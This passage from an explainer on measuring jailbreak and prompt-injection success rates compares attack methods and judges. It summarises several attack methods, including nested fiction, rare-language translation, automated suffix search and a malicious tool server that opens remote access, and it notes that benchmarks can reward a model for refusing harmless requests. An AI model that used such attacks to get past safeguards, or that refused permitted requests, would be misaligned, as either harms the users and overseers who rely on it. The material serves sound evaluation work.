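The curve could also flatten because attempts depend on each other. If the attacker sends the same text to a target that always answers it the same way, 100 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Setting the temperature to zero is supposed to make the answers repeat, but it doesn't always. When Monteuuis and colleagues put 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature zero, the replies were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results of different attacks can also be related, because a target that recognises one disguise will probably recognise similar ones.

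An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the target's defences, can instead make the curve rise faster than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on later attempts. A published curve shows only the net result, so a reader needs the outcome of each attempt at each goal to separate the effect of unequal goals from that of dependent attempts.

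### Claude Opus 5 at one and fifteen attempts

The newer figures show a similar shortfall at much lower rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the chance that an indirect injection succeeds within one attempt and within 15. The last column is calculated from the first.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Prediction for 15 from equal chances |
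|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

All three models do better at 15 attempts than they would if every attempt had the same chance of success. For Opus 5 the gap is small, and rounding accounts for part of it. A one-shot rate that rounds to 0.2% may be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would give between 2.2% and 3.7% at 15 attempts. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is far too wide for rounding to explain.

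The gap between the models also changes with the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol is about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 on the first attempt and ten times as vulnerable within 15 attempts. A single attempt on Sol succeeds more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

The news aggregator TechFeed reports that this benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. If Anthropic had run one trial of 15 attempts on each scenario, the lowest rate above zero would be 1 in 28, or 3.6%, so the 2.0% must be an average over more trials. The weakness could be concentrated in one scenario. If 5.6% of attempts succeeded in that scenario and none succeeded in the other 27, the rates would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% for 15. A smaller weakness in each of several scenarios could produce similar rates, and a developer would want to know which it is before trying to fix it.

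The Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 figures come from different benchmarks, so the fall from 4.7% to 0.2% can't be attributed to the change of model alone. According to TechFeed, the new benchmark replaced an older one called Agent Red Teaming after Claude models had come close to its limit. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested on the same benchmark, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%.

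A headline figure can be a rate per attack rather than an ASR at k, even when the test allowed many attempts. Anthropic's earlier browser post, for example, gave rates per attack from a test that allowed 100 attempts per environment.

### One response against 392

Researchers have also ranked attack methods by success rates measured with very different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. This jailbreak leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, the automated search for a harmful suffix.

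The GCG figure of 0.31 is a one-shot rate. The researchers ran 500 steps of the search on each request, then used the final suffix to generate a single response. The Generation Exploitation figure of 0.89 is close to an ASR at 392, because they sampled eight responses from each of 49 combinations of settings for every request. A scoring model picked the most promising of these 392 responses, and the judge assessed that one.

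With 392 attempts, even a weak attack looks strong. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues don't conclude that GCG is the better attack, because nobody had compared the two with a similar number of attempts. They suggest doing so by testing 392 of the 500 suffixes GCG produces as it runs.

They checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had claimed. For two Llama 2 models, they sampled 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 combinations of settings. The one-shot ASR stayed at around 0.2 under nearly all combinations and changed only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

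The results for individual requests explain why. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests that had been easy, and raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on a number of others. These changes cancel out in the one-shot average, but over 49 attempts a small chance grows quickly, while an easy request that has become a little harder will still succeed eventually. In terms of the invented targets, the random settings moved the model roughly from C towards A. The gain came from combining random settings with many attempts, so a tester who allowed only one response would hardly have noticed it.

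### A lead that turns into a deficit

Nguyen and colleagues varied the budget to see how it affected the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, over 50 harmful requests. DeepInception wraps the request in layers of science fiction. Rewriting has the target rephrase the request repeatedly until the target no longer refuses.

| | Original budget | ASR | Revised budget | ASR |
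|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 points under the original budgets but trailed by 50 points when each attack could produce at most five candidate responses per request.

The reversal shows that the original ranking depended on the set-up, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attempts, because for rewriting Nguyen and colleagues cut both the budget and the number of separate searches. Each round of a search starts from the last one, so a single search can get stuck in a bad wording, while five searches explore different ones. They also ran each version only once and don't claim statistical significance, though a swing of 82 points is hard to attribute to chance.

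The DeepInception half of the experiment is easier to interpret because it changes only the number of responses. If every request had a 32% chance of success per response, at least one of five responses would succeed for 85% of requests. The measured rate was 66%, so here too some requests were much harder than others.

Attacks that produce the same number of responses can still use different amounts of computation. Rewriting also uses the model to rephrase requests and check for refusals, and GCG needs hundreds of search steps before it produces its one response. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the success rate against the budget, to show whether one attack leads at every budget or only at the one the researchers happened to choose.

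### Asking again without any attack

If extra attempts raise the success rate of any method, an attack that takes 50 attempts has to beat 50 attempts at the plain request to show that it helps. Researchers often compare it with a single plain request instead. Chu and colleagues did this in an evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, where the jailbreaks got about 50 attempts per request and the plain requests got one.

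Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain-request test on Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that evaluation, with the same 160 requests. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a very high temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original evaluation, the single plain request had succeeded 31% of the time, the best jailbreak 88% (with a margin of four points), and most of the other jailbreaks less than 60%. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but on these figures repeating the plain request worked better than most of the jailbreaks.

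Testing at a high temperature is reasonable when the attacker controls the settings, as anyone running an open-weight model does, but the results are less informative about ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. They sent Llama 2 7B each of their 50 requests 100 times, with identical wording.

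| Judge | 1 response | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 0% | 50% |

Every judge found no successful attacks when the model gave one response per request, but at least one when it gave 100. A perfect record over 50 single responses is weak evidence that a model will resist repeated attempts. If each response had a 0.7% chance of being a successful attack, a test of that size would find no successes about 71% of the time, but about half the requests would succeed within 100 attempts.

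The judges disagree widely because they define success differently, and repeated attempts widen the gap because each response gives a judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, then with 50 attempts per goal it will pass at least one response for about 39.5% of goals, even if the target never really helps. This applies to the 83% as well, since very high temperatures tend to produce rambling text that a judge may misread. Researchers who validate a judge on single responses therefore need to check it again on the best of many responses.

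The true figure in the Ollama experiment is probably well below 100%. The refusal-phrase search showed only that each request got at least one answer without a listed phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent. One of the researchers read the responses and judged that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. That reading was informal and followed no fixed criteria, but its result was close to that of the strictest of the three judges.

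Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out. They call this a hypothesis because some of the extra successes could be incoherent replies that the judge wrongly counted. Even the 42% is high for a model that refused every request the first time. But Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, so the figure can't be applied to current systems.

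### Success once and success every time

ASR at k gives full credit for a single success, even if the other k − 1 attempts failed. Someone who wants a dependable attack will find that too generous. Monteuuis and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, propose the opposite rule, under which a jailbreak prompt counts only if it passes all of k evaluations. With independent evaluations and a fixed chance p,

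chance of success in all k evaluations = p^k

An attack can be counted as successful if it works at least once in k attempts, or only if it works in all k. At k = 1, both rules give the ordinary one-shot rate, but the two rates diverge quickly as k grows. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten tries and a 0.1% chance of working in all ten. With more attempts, the stricter rate falls towards the share of goals on which the attack never fails.

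Monteuuis and colleagues tested four automated attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When they required a prompt to succeed in ten evaluations instead of one, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 points. For an attack called PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. If every prompt had succeeded in each evaluation with the same 96% probability, only 66% would have succeeded in all ten, so the failures were concentrated in a few unreliable prompts. The attacks ranked in the same order under both requirements.

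They present these drops as a sign that lucky draws inflate published rates, but most of the randomness came from the judge. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it gave the same verdict on the same text every time, the drop disappeared. If the target's replies had varied between harmful and harmless across the ten evaluations, a consistent judge would still have marked some of them harmless. The experiment therefore shows that a judge with random verdicts can distort an ASR, but it is much weaker evidence that the jailbreaks themselves work only some of the time.

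The evidence is also weaker than it appears. The main text describes an evaluation set of ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the success rate in a single run by ten percentage points. The appendix gives confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts, although the set comes from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 behaviours.

Anyone building a collection of attacks can apparently select prompts for reliability. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only prompts that had already succeeded ten times in a row, the share that later passed all ten evaluations rose by 12 to 30 percentage points.

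The right rule depends on what the attacker or tester needs. Someone asking a chatbot for forbidden instructions can read each reply and stop at the first good one, so the relevant measure is success in any of k tries, where k is the number the service would realistically allow. A person who plants an instruction in one email to one assistant may get a single chance and never learn the result, so the one-shot rate fits better. Success in all of k tries matters most to a developer who reruns old attacks to check a patch, because an attack that succeeds half the time will seem to be fixed in half of the reruns even if the patch did nothing.

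## How the judge and the choice of goals change the rate

Even when evaluators agree on a denominator and a number of attempts, the ASR still depends on the judge and the goals. It counts the judge's verdicts, so it can change with the judge even if every response stays the same. If the goals include harmless questions, it can also count answers as successful attacks when the model has done nothing wrong.

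### Five kinds of judge

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it. The judges were trained classifiers in 39 papers, prompted language models in 35, searches for refusal phrases in 14 and human readers in 13, and many papers combined several. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most papers used the definition that came with a borrowed dataset, classifier or judge prompt.

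A refusal-phrase search counts a response as a success if it contains nothing from a list of phrases such as "I cannot help". The search takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it also counts jokes and nonsense as successes. In an example from Wan and colleagues, it counted an attack as successful when a model asked for fake news wrote a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. The search can also miss real successes, such as when a model apologises first and then helps. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of persuasion attacks in which a phrase search found no successes on any model, while another judge put the rate as high as 43% on GPT models.

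A trained classifier is a model tuned on labelled examples to separate harmful from harmless text. Its errors depend on the categories it was trained on and the text it is given. OpenAI's Moderation tool, for example, has no category for misinformation. The tool also scores the response without the request, and Wan and colleagues found that it flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

A prompted model is a general chat model that receives the request, the response and written instructions for judging them. Its verdicts depend on those instructions and, if it gives marks, on the pass mark. One such judge in the same study marked responses from 1 to 5. The ASR was 4.6% when marks of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 did. A judge's errors can also vary with the type of attack. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), GPT-4o missed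 none of the harmful responses to automated attacks, but it often counted partial answers and harmful text unrelated to the request as successes. It missed some harmful responses when human attackers worked over several turns.

For agents, a program can search the record of actions for a particular event, such as a call to a forbidden tool. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses such deterministic checks for 10 of its 25 types of attack on agents that reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. A prompted model judges the other 15, where success depends on what a reply means. In one scenario, a malicious server reports that a task went well while it opens remote access to the machine, and only the record reveals that access.

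A deterministic check finds only the events its author thought of, so it can miss an attacker who reaches the goal by another route. It can also correctly detect that an attack succeeded without measuring how well the model resists attacks. For example, one COPEX attack redirects network traffic where the model can't see it, so it succeeds against every model.

Birhan and colleagues compared the two scoring methods on six attacks and four models, running five variants of each attack once per model, for 120 runs in total. The two methods produced different ASRs under matched configurations. Each pairing of attack and model had only five runs, so a single verdict changes its ASR by 20 percentage points, and the design is better at detecting a difference than at measuring its size. The comparison used Claude Opus 4.7 as the model judge, but the main benchmark used Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result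 doesn't measure the error in the benchmark's average ASR of 64.4%.

Other judges are usually checked against human readers, but these readers also disagree with each other. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Human judges are also limited by what they know. Wan and colleagues point out that a reader who can tell whether code would work may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

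### How judge errors change the rate

As before, α is the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Real successes make up a share α of all responses and failures make up 1 − α, so with one response per goal

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge's false positives matter most for the most resistant systems. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. If the true rate is 10%, the expected ASR is 9% + 4.5%, or 13.5%, and a third of the counted successes are false. If the true rate is 1%, the expected ASR is about 5.9%, and most of the counted successes are false. A target that never fails would still have an expected ASR of 5%.

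*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports a human study in which automated judges overestimated the attack success rate by up to 213%, or more than three times the human figure.

If a judge has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on two targets, the expected gap between their ASRs is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The gap shrinks, but the order stays correct as long as TPR is higher than FPR. Neither result is guaranteed if the judge's error rates differ between targets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60 because its error rates differ.

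These figures are enough to work out the error rates. With α at 0.5, an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR is 0.6. The sum of TPR and FPR is twice the ASR, which is 0.92 for the first target and 1.20 for the second. For 100 responses from each target, that gives:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes counted | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
| Failures wrongly counted | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
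| Wrong verdicts in total | 20 | 20 |
| ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each target. On target A, most are successful attacks that it marks as failures. On target B, most are failed attacks that it marks as successes, so B looks 14 points more vulnerable than A.

Wan and colleagues found a real case of this. They used the GCG suffix attack on two small Meta models, with the same 520 harmful requests for each, and gave the 1,040 responses to eight judges. One of them also labelled every response by hand. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

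| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
| HarmBench classifier | 23 (4.4%) | 10 (1.9%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 18 (3.5%) | 40 (7.7%) |

Llama 3 looks safer than Llama 2 under the HarmBench classifier and more vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation, while the human labels show little difference between them. The HarmBench classifier detected 17 of the 22 real successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3, and most of those it missed on Llama 3 were fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, nearly all of them refusals.

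Under the other six judges, the two models are within a point of each other, and the HarmBench gap isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A second attack, which disables refusal inside the model, beats GCG by 58 to 91 points across all eight judges. Changing the judge is unlikely to reverse a gap that wide, but it can easily reverse one of two or three points.

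A judge can be unreliable even when its overall rate is close to a human reader's. OpenAI Moderation counted 58 successes across both models and the human reader counted 48, which gives similar ASRs of 5.6% and 4.6%, but only 13 responses appear in both counts.

A judge's error rate can also depend on the model's style or the attack used on it. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a style of safe reply that two judges often mistook for harmful help. They also suggest that attacks using meaningless strings of characters may cause more garbled replies. Some judges wrongly count these replies as successes, which would inflate the attack's measured success rate.

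### Correcting for the judge's errors

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For both targets, with ASRs of 0.46 and 0.60, this is 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, which is the true rate.

The correction works only if the judge's error rates hold for the model being tested. Applying OpenAI Moderation's overall TPR of 27% and FPR of 4.5%, from the study by Wan and colleagues, to each model separately would give a corrected ASR of 14.0% for Llama 3 and −4.8% for Llama 2. Human judges found 5.0% and 4.2%. The formula gives an impossible negative rate whenever the measured ASR is below the assumed FPR. Dividing by TPR − FPR also multiplies chance variation in the measured ASR, here by more than four.

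Published error rates aren't always defined the way the formula requires. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a "false positive rate" of 3.7% for its judge, which appears to be 10 false successes out of all 270 responses. The judge's other figures imply that people labelled only about 75 of those responses as failures, so the FPR to use in the formula is about 13%.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured how far four judges departed from human labels on 596 responses. The developers of HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, had collected these responses to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. In the table, precision is the share of counted successes that are real, and recall is another name for TPR. The ASRs are calculated from Gao's figures.

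| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The same responses could give an ASR of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. Gao concludes that dedicated classifiers count too many successes and prompted models miss too many, and recommends classifiers. The measurements are useful, but other studies don't support these conclusions as a general rule. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of 48 real successes and counted only six failures as successes. The judge closest to the human labels was GPT-4o prompted with written criteria, with a kappa of 0.81.

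Small prompted models can do well too. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the general chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct reached a kappa of 0.94 against human raters. Llama Guard 3, a dedicated classifier, reached 0.90 on 97 responses, and all five of its errors were false successes. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the prompted models, which may explain some of their misses. The HarmBench classifier may also have had an advantage because the data was collected to validate it. A judge's error rates on one set of responses are a poor predictor of its error rates on another.

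Gao also suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. This works for the HarmBench classifier, where 53% becomes 44%, close to the 45% from human judgments. But it only removes false successes and can't restore missed ones, so for Phi-3.5-mini it lowers the ASR from 36% to 29%, further from the truth. Gao acknowledges that the correction doesn't fix low recall.

Precision also changes with the true success rate, even if TPR and FPR stay the same. In Gao's data, nearly half the responses were real successes. If only 5% were, the HarmBench classifier's precision would fall from 84% to about 24%, because it would have far more failures to misjudge. A precision figure from one test therefore shouldn't be used to correct the results of another test with a very different success rate.

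### False positives over many attempts

A judge's false successes build up over repeated attempts just as real ones do. If its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of k harmless responses is 1 − (1 − FPR)^k:

| FPR | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful would report an ASR of about 63% after 100 attempts per goal, even for a target that never gave harmful help. To keep that false ASR below 5%, the judge could make this mistake on only about one harmless response in 2,000. Showing that a judge's error rate is that low would take about 6,000 harmless responses without a single error.

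Missed successes matter less as the number of attempts per goal increases. If a judge detects 70% of real successes and a goal has three of them, it will detect at least one about 97% of the time. With many attempts, a low false positive rate therefore usually matters more than a high true positive rate.

A judge's errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. If a judge always misclassifies one style of refusal, it may make the same mistake on every attempt at some goals and never on others, and the false rate then levels off as attempts increase. The correction formula above doesn't apply to ASR at k, because it assumes one response per goal.

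Human reviewers can check only the responses that the judge marks as successful attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* used GPT-4o as a first filter for automated attacks, and human reviewers then read the responses it marked as successful. This removes false successes with much less reading than checking every response, but it can't recover real successes that the filter rejected. It is therefore risky for the human multi-turn attacks, where GPT-4o missed more successes.

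### An attack that ranks first and last

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each, using the same three judges as in their Ollama experiment. The prompted judge, a Qwen3 model, scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The table shows results for four of the attacks, combined across the three models.

| Attack | Phrase search | Classifier | Prompted model |
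|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (another model refines the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu, and translates the reply back. It ranks first of the eight attacks under the phrase search and the classifier, and last under the prompted model. No judge is always stricter than another. For DeepInception, the classifier found no successes, while the prompted model found 56 out of 150. For the low-resource attack, the classifier found 90 more successes than the prompted model.

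A disagreement like this doesn't show which judge is wrong, so Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one model, Vicuna. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 responses as successes, so at least 21 of those were only translations. The prompted model had counted three successes. Its figure is probably closer to the truth, although the researchers don't say how many of the 19 responses that weren't translations were useful.

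The three methods also handled multiple responses differently. The phrase search counted a goal as achieved if any response passed, while the classifier scored only one response, selected by a separate model. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels. The same model wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, so its verdicts on those two attacks aren't independent. The persuasion attack's first place under that judge is therefore much weaker evidence than the collapse of the translation attack.

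### Garak's scores under a different judge

Companies often test models with automatic scanners, which run many attacks and report an ASR for each. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a widely used open-source scanner whose built-in judges are mostly fixed rules. They ran 25 attack categories against three models, three times each, and collected about 23,000 responses. They compared Garak's verdicts with those of Grok-4.1, prompted to judge the same responses.

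The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading. Random mistakes are unlikely to explain a rate of 97%, so the judges were probably applying nearly opposite definitions of success in that category.

To decide whether Grok or Garak's rules judged better, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the responses in the 22 unstable categories. Grok agreed with it 89% of the time and Garak's rules 72%. These figures measure agreement with another model, and two prompted models may share the same mistakes. The researchers also checked GPT-5.2 against one human reader on 200 responses. The two agreed on 93%, and GPT-5.2 counted ten false successes and missed four real ones.

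Fixed rules did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories. In the category that tests whether a model reproduces memorised text, the rules agreed with GPT-5.2 on 88% of responses, compared with 79% for Grok, perhaps because an exact search suits that task. Overall agreement was highest, at 89.9%, when Grok replaced the rules in 17 categories, slightly more than the 89.3% when it replaced them in all 22. Both judges did poorly in a category on controversial topics, with 51% and 60% agreement, which suggests that the attack had no clear success criterion.

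Erez and colleagues put the uncertainty from the choice of judge at up to 33 points either way. That range assumes that every disagreement within a category goes in the same direction, so it's better read as a worst case than as a typical error.

### When the goals aren't harmful

Badly chosen goals make an attack success rate misleading even if the judge is perfect. The 160 requests in JailbreakRadar, an evaluation by Chu and colleagues, fall into 16 categories based on the usage policies of large AI companies. When the researchers sent these requests without any attack, between 31% (Llama 2 7B) and 52% (Vicuna 7B) were counted as successes. In some categories, including adult content, the figure reached 80% to 94%.

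Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. The adult-content category includes requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Answering these wouldn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

They then compared the ten requests on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. It banned political campaigning, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that answering one request would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the ten ask whether the model *can* do something, such as help to build a lobbying tool, without giving enough detail for it to do so. The one judged a clear violation asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama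 3 refused it.

Chu and colleagues highlighted this category because jailbreaks reached an ASR of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. But only one of the ten requests is a clear violation, so clear violations can account for at most 10 percentage points of that rate. Counting every borderline request as a violation raises the maximum to 80 points, so any rate above 80% must include answers that broke no rule.

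A test of attack success should consist of requests that a model ought to refuse. Including other requests weakens the test's content validity, which is the extent to which its items represent what it is supposed to measure. The judge may be right that the model answered one of these other requests, but the answer is no evidence of a safety failure.

If a share b of the requests is harmless, a model that answers all of those and no others gets an ASR of b. Llama 2's 31% is about 50 of the 160 requests, so 50 harmless requests would be enough to produce that score without any misbehaviour. Nobody knows whether this happened, because Chouldechova and colleagues published individual verdicts on only ten requests. Such a test also rewards excessive caution, since a model can lower its ASR by refusing harmless requests, such as one to explain a subscription.

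Even a list made up entirely of harmful requests can give some subjects too much weight. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests that earlier researchers had selected to avoid near-duplicates. The selection still has four requests for fake news and three for help with hacking government databases, so these two subjects make up 14% of the score. The subject also affects the judge's accuracy, as with the fake news that the HarmBench classifier missed.

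The difficulty of the requests also matters, especially when testers compare harm categories. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing categories with requests of unequal difficulty to giving a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech. If adult content has a higher ASR, its requests may just be milder. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of requests are samples of what people ask a deployed system. The two rates then measure how often the system misbehaves on each subject in ordinary use, though they still don't show that it is inherently weaker on one of them.

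## From attack success rate to a resistance score out of 100

Some leaderboards and research papers give a mark for the defender instead of a success rate for the attacker. Suppose an attacker reaches 12 of 100 goals. The ASR is 12 ÷ 100, or 0.12, which leaves 0.88, and multiplying by 100 gives a resistance score of 88:

resistance score = 100 × (1 − ASR)

A target scores 100 if no attack in the test succeeded and 0 if the attacker reached every goal.

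### The same count, turned round

Subtracting the score from 100 gives the ASR, so the two contain the same information. The uncertainty is also the same. For 12 successes in 100, the 95% interval of 7% to 20% for the ASR becomes 80 to 93 for the score.

Every choice made in measuring the attack success rate also affects the score. In the earlier example with 500 attempts, counting by attempt instead of by goal raises the score from 88 to 94. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 would score 95.3, 66.4 or 37, depending on whether attackers got one, ten or 100 attempts. A judge's false positives can also keep a perfectly resistant target below 100.

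The score is convenient because higher is better, as on most other benchmarks. But the term "attack success rate" may prompt a reader to ask which attacks the tester used and who decided that they had worked, while "88 out of 100" looks like an exam mark. A reader could easily take it for the share of all possible attacks that the model would withstand, or for the chance that the model is safe. A tester can prevent this by printing the details next to the score, for example "88 (12 of 100 goals reached, five attempts each, judged by a trained classifier)".

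### One point near the top of the scale

A one-point rise in the score from 98 to 99 halves the number of successful attacks, from two in 100 to one, while a rise from 50 to 51 reduces it by only 2%, from 50 in 100 to 49. Three common ways to compare two ASRs are the difference (one minus the other), the ratio (one divided by the other) and the odds ratio. The odds of an attack succeeding are ASR ÷ (1 − ASR), and the odds ratio is the odds for one target divided by the odds for the other.

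| Change in score | Difference in points | Ratio of ASRs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| 50 to 51 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 98 to 99 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 99.5 to 99.8 | 0.3 | 2.50 | 2.51 |

The last row matches the one-attempt results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, whose ASRs were 0.5% and 0.2%. Their scores differ by only 0.3 points, but attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 2.5 times as often as attacks on Opus 5. Because Anthropic rounded the rates, the true ratio could be from 1.8 to 3.7. Within 15 attempts, the scores were 94.5 and 98.0, so the difference grew to 3.5 points, while the ratio was only 2.75.

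The difference is the right comparison for estimating how many incidents a change would prevent. If a service faces 10,000 single attempts, a fall in the ASR from 0.5% to 0.2% means about 20 successes instead of 50. The ratio is more useful for judging the attacker's effort. If every attempt is equally likely to succeed, the attacker needs an average of 500 attempts per success instead of 200. The ratio has to be between ASRs, because dividing the resistance scores (99.8 by 99.5) gives 1.003, which makes the two targets look almost identical.

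The odds ratio helps when testers compare improvements from very different starting points. A target whose score rises from 1 to 2 resists twice as many goals, and one whose score rises from 98 to 99 fails to resist half as many. The odds ratio is 2.02 in both cases, while the ratio of the old ASR to the new one is 1.01 in the first case and 2 in the second. But most people find odds unintuitive, and at low ASRs the odds ratio is almost the same as the simpler ratio.

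Ratios are also unstable when few attacks succeed. In a test with 100 goals, scores of 98 and 99 differ by one goal, which could easily be luck. A tester needs about 2,300 independent cases per target to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in attack success rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 0.5% to 0.2%, the number is about 6,100. If no attacks succeed against the better target, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero.

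### Three published versions

An early public example is Haize Labs' *Introducing the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard* (2024). Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems, sent models the prompts from eight existing datasets. Two models, LlamaGuard and GPT-4, judged the responses, and people checked their judgments. The score was the percentage of prompts that got a safe response. GPT-4 and Claude 2 led by a wide margin, but Haize Labs couldn't tell whether this was because the models themselves were resistant or because their developers had added separate filters.

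This leaderboard's score measures less than its name suggests. Some of the datasets contain attacks, such as prompts that had already succeeded against another model. Others contain harmful questions in plain words, so the score partly measures whether a model refuses a direct request. Haize Labs chose readable prompts because it considered gibberish unrealistic and easy to filter out. It also said it wanted to move away from fixed datasets.

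Maloyan's PhD thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), uses 1 − ASR as an indicator of robustness on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the thesis concerns language models that judge other models' answers, where an attack succeeds if it changes the verdict. Maloyan's strongest attack had an ASR of 73.8% against the small model Gemma-3-4B and 19.3% against a committee of seven models. These correspond to resistance scores of 26.2 and 80.7 out of 100.

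Google DeepMind uses an Attack Resistance Rate (ARR). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of scenarios in which the attack failed. The paper also reports ARR@k, the share of scenarios in which none of the first k attempts succeeded. ARR@k equals 100% minus ASR at k, and has the advantage of including the number of attempts in its name.

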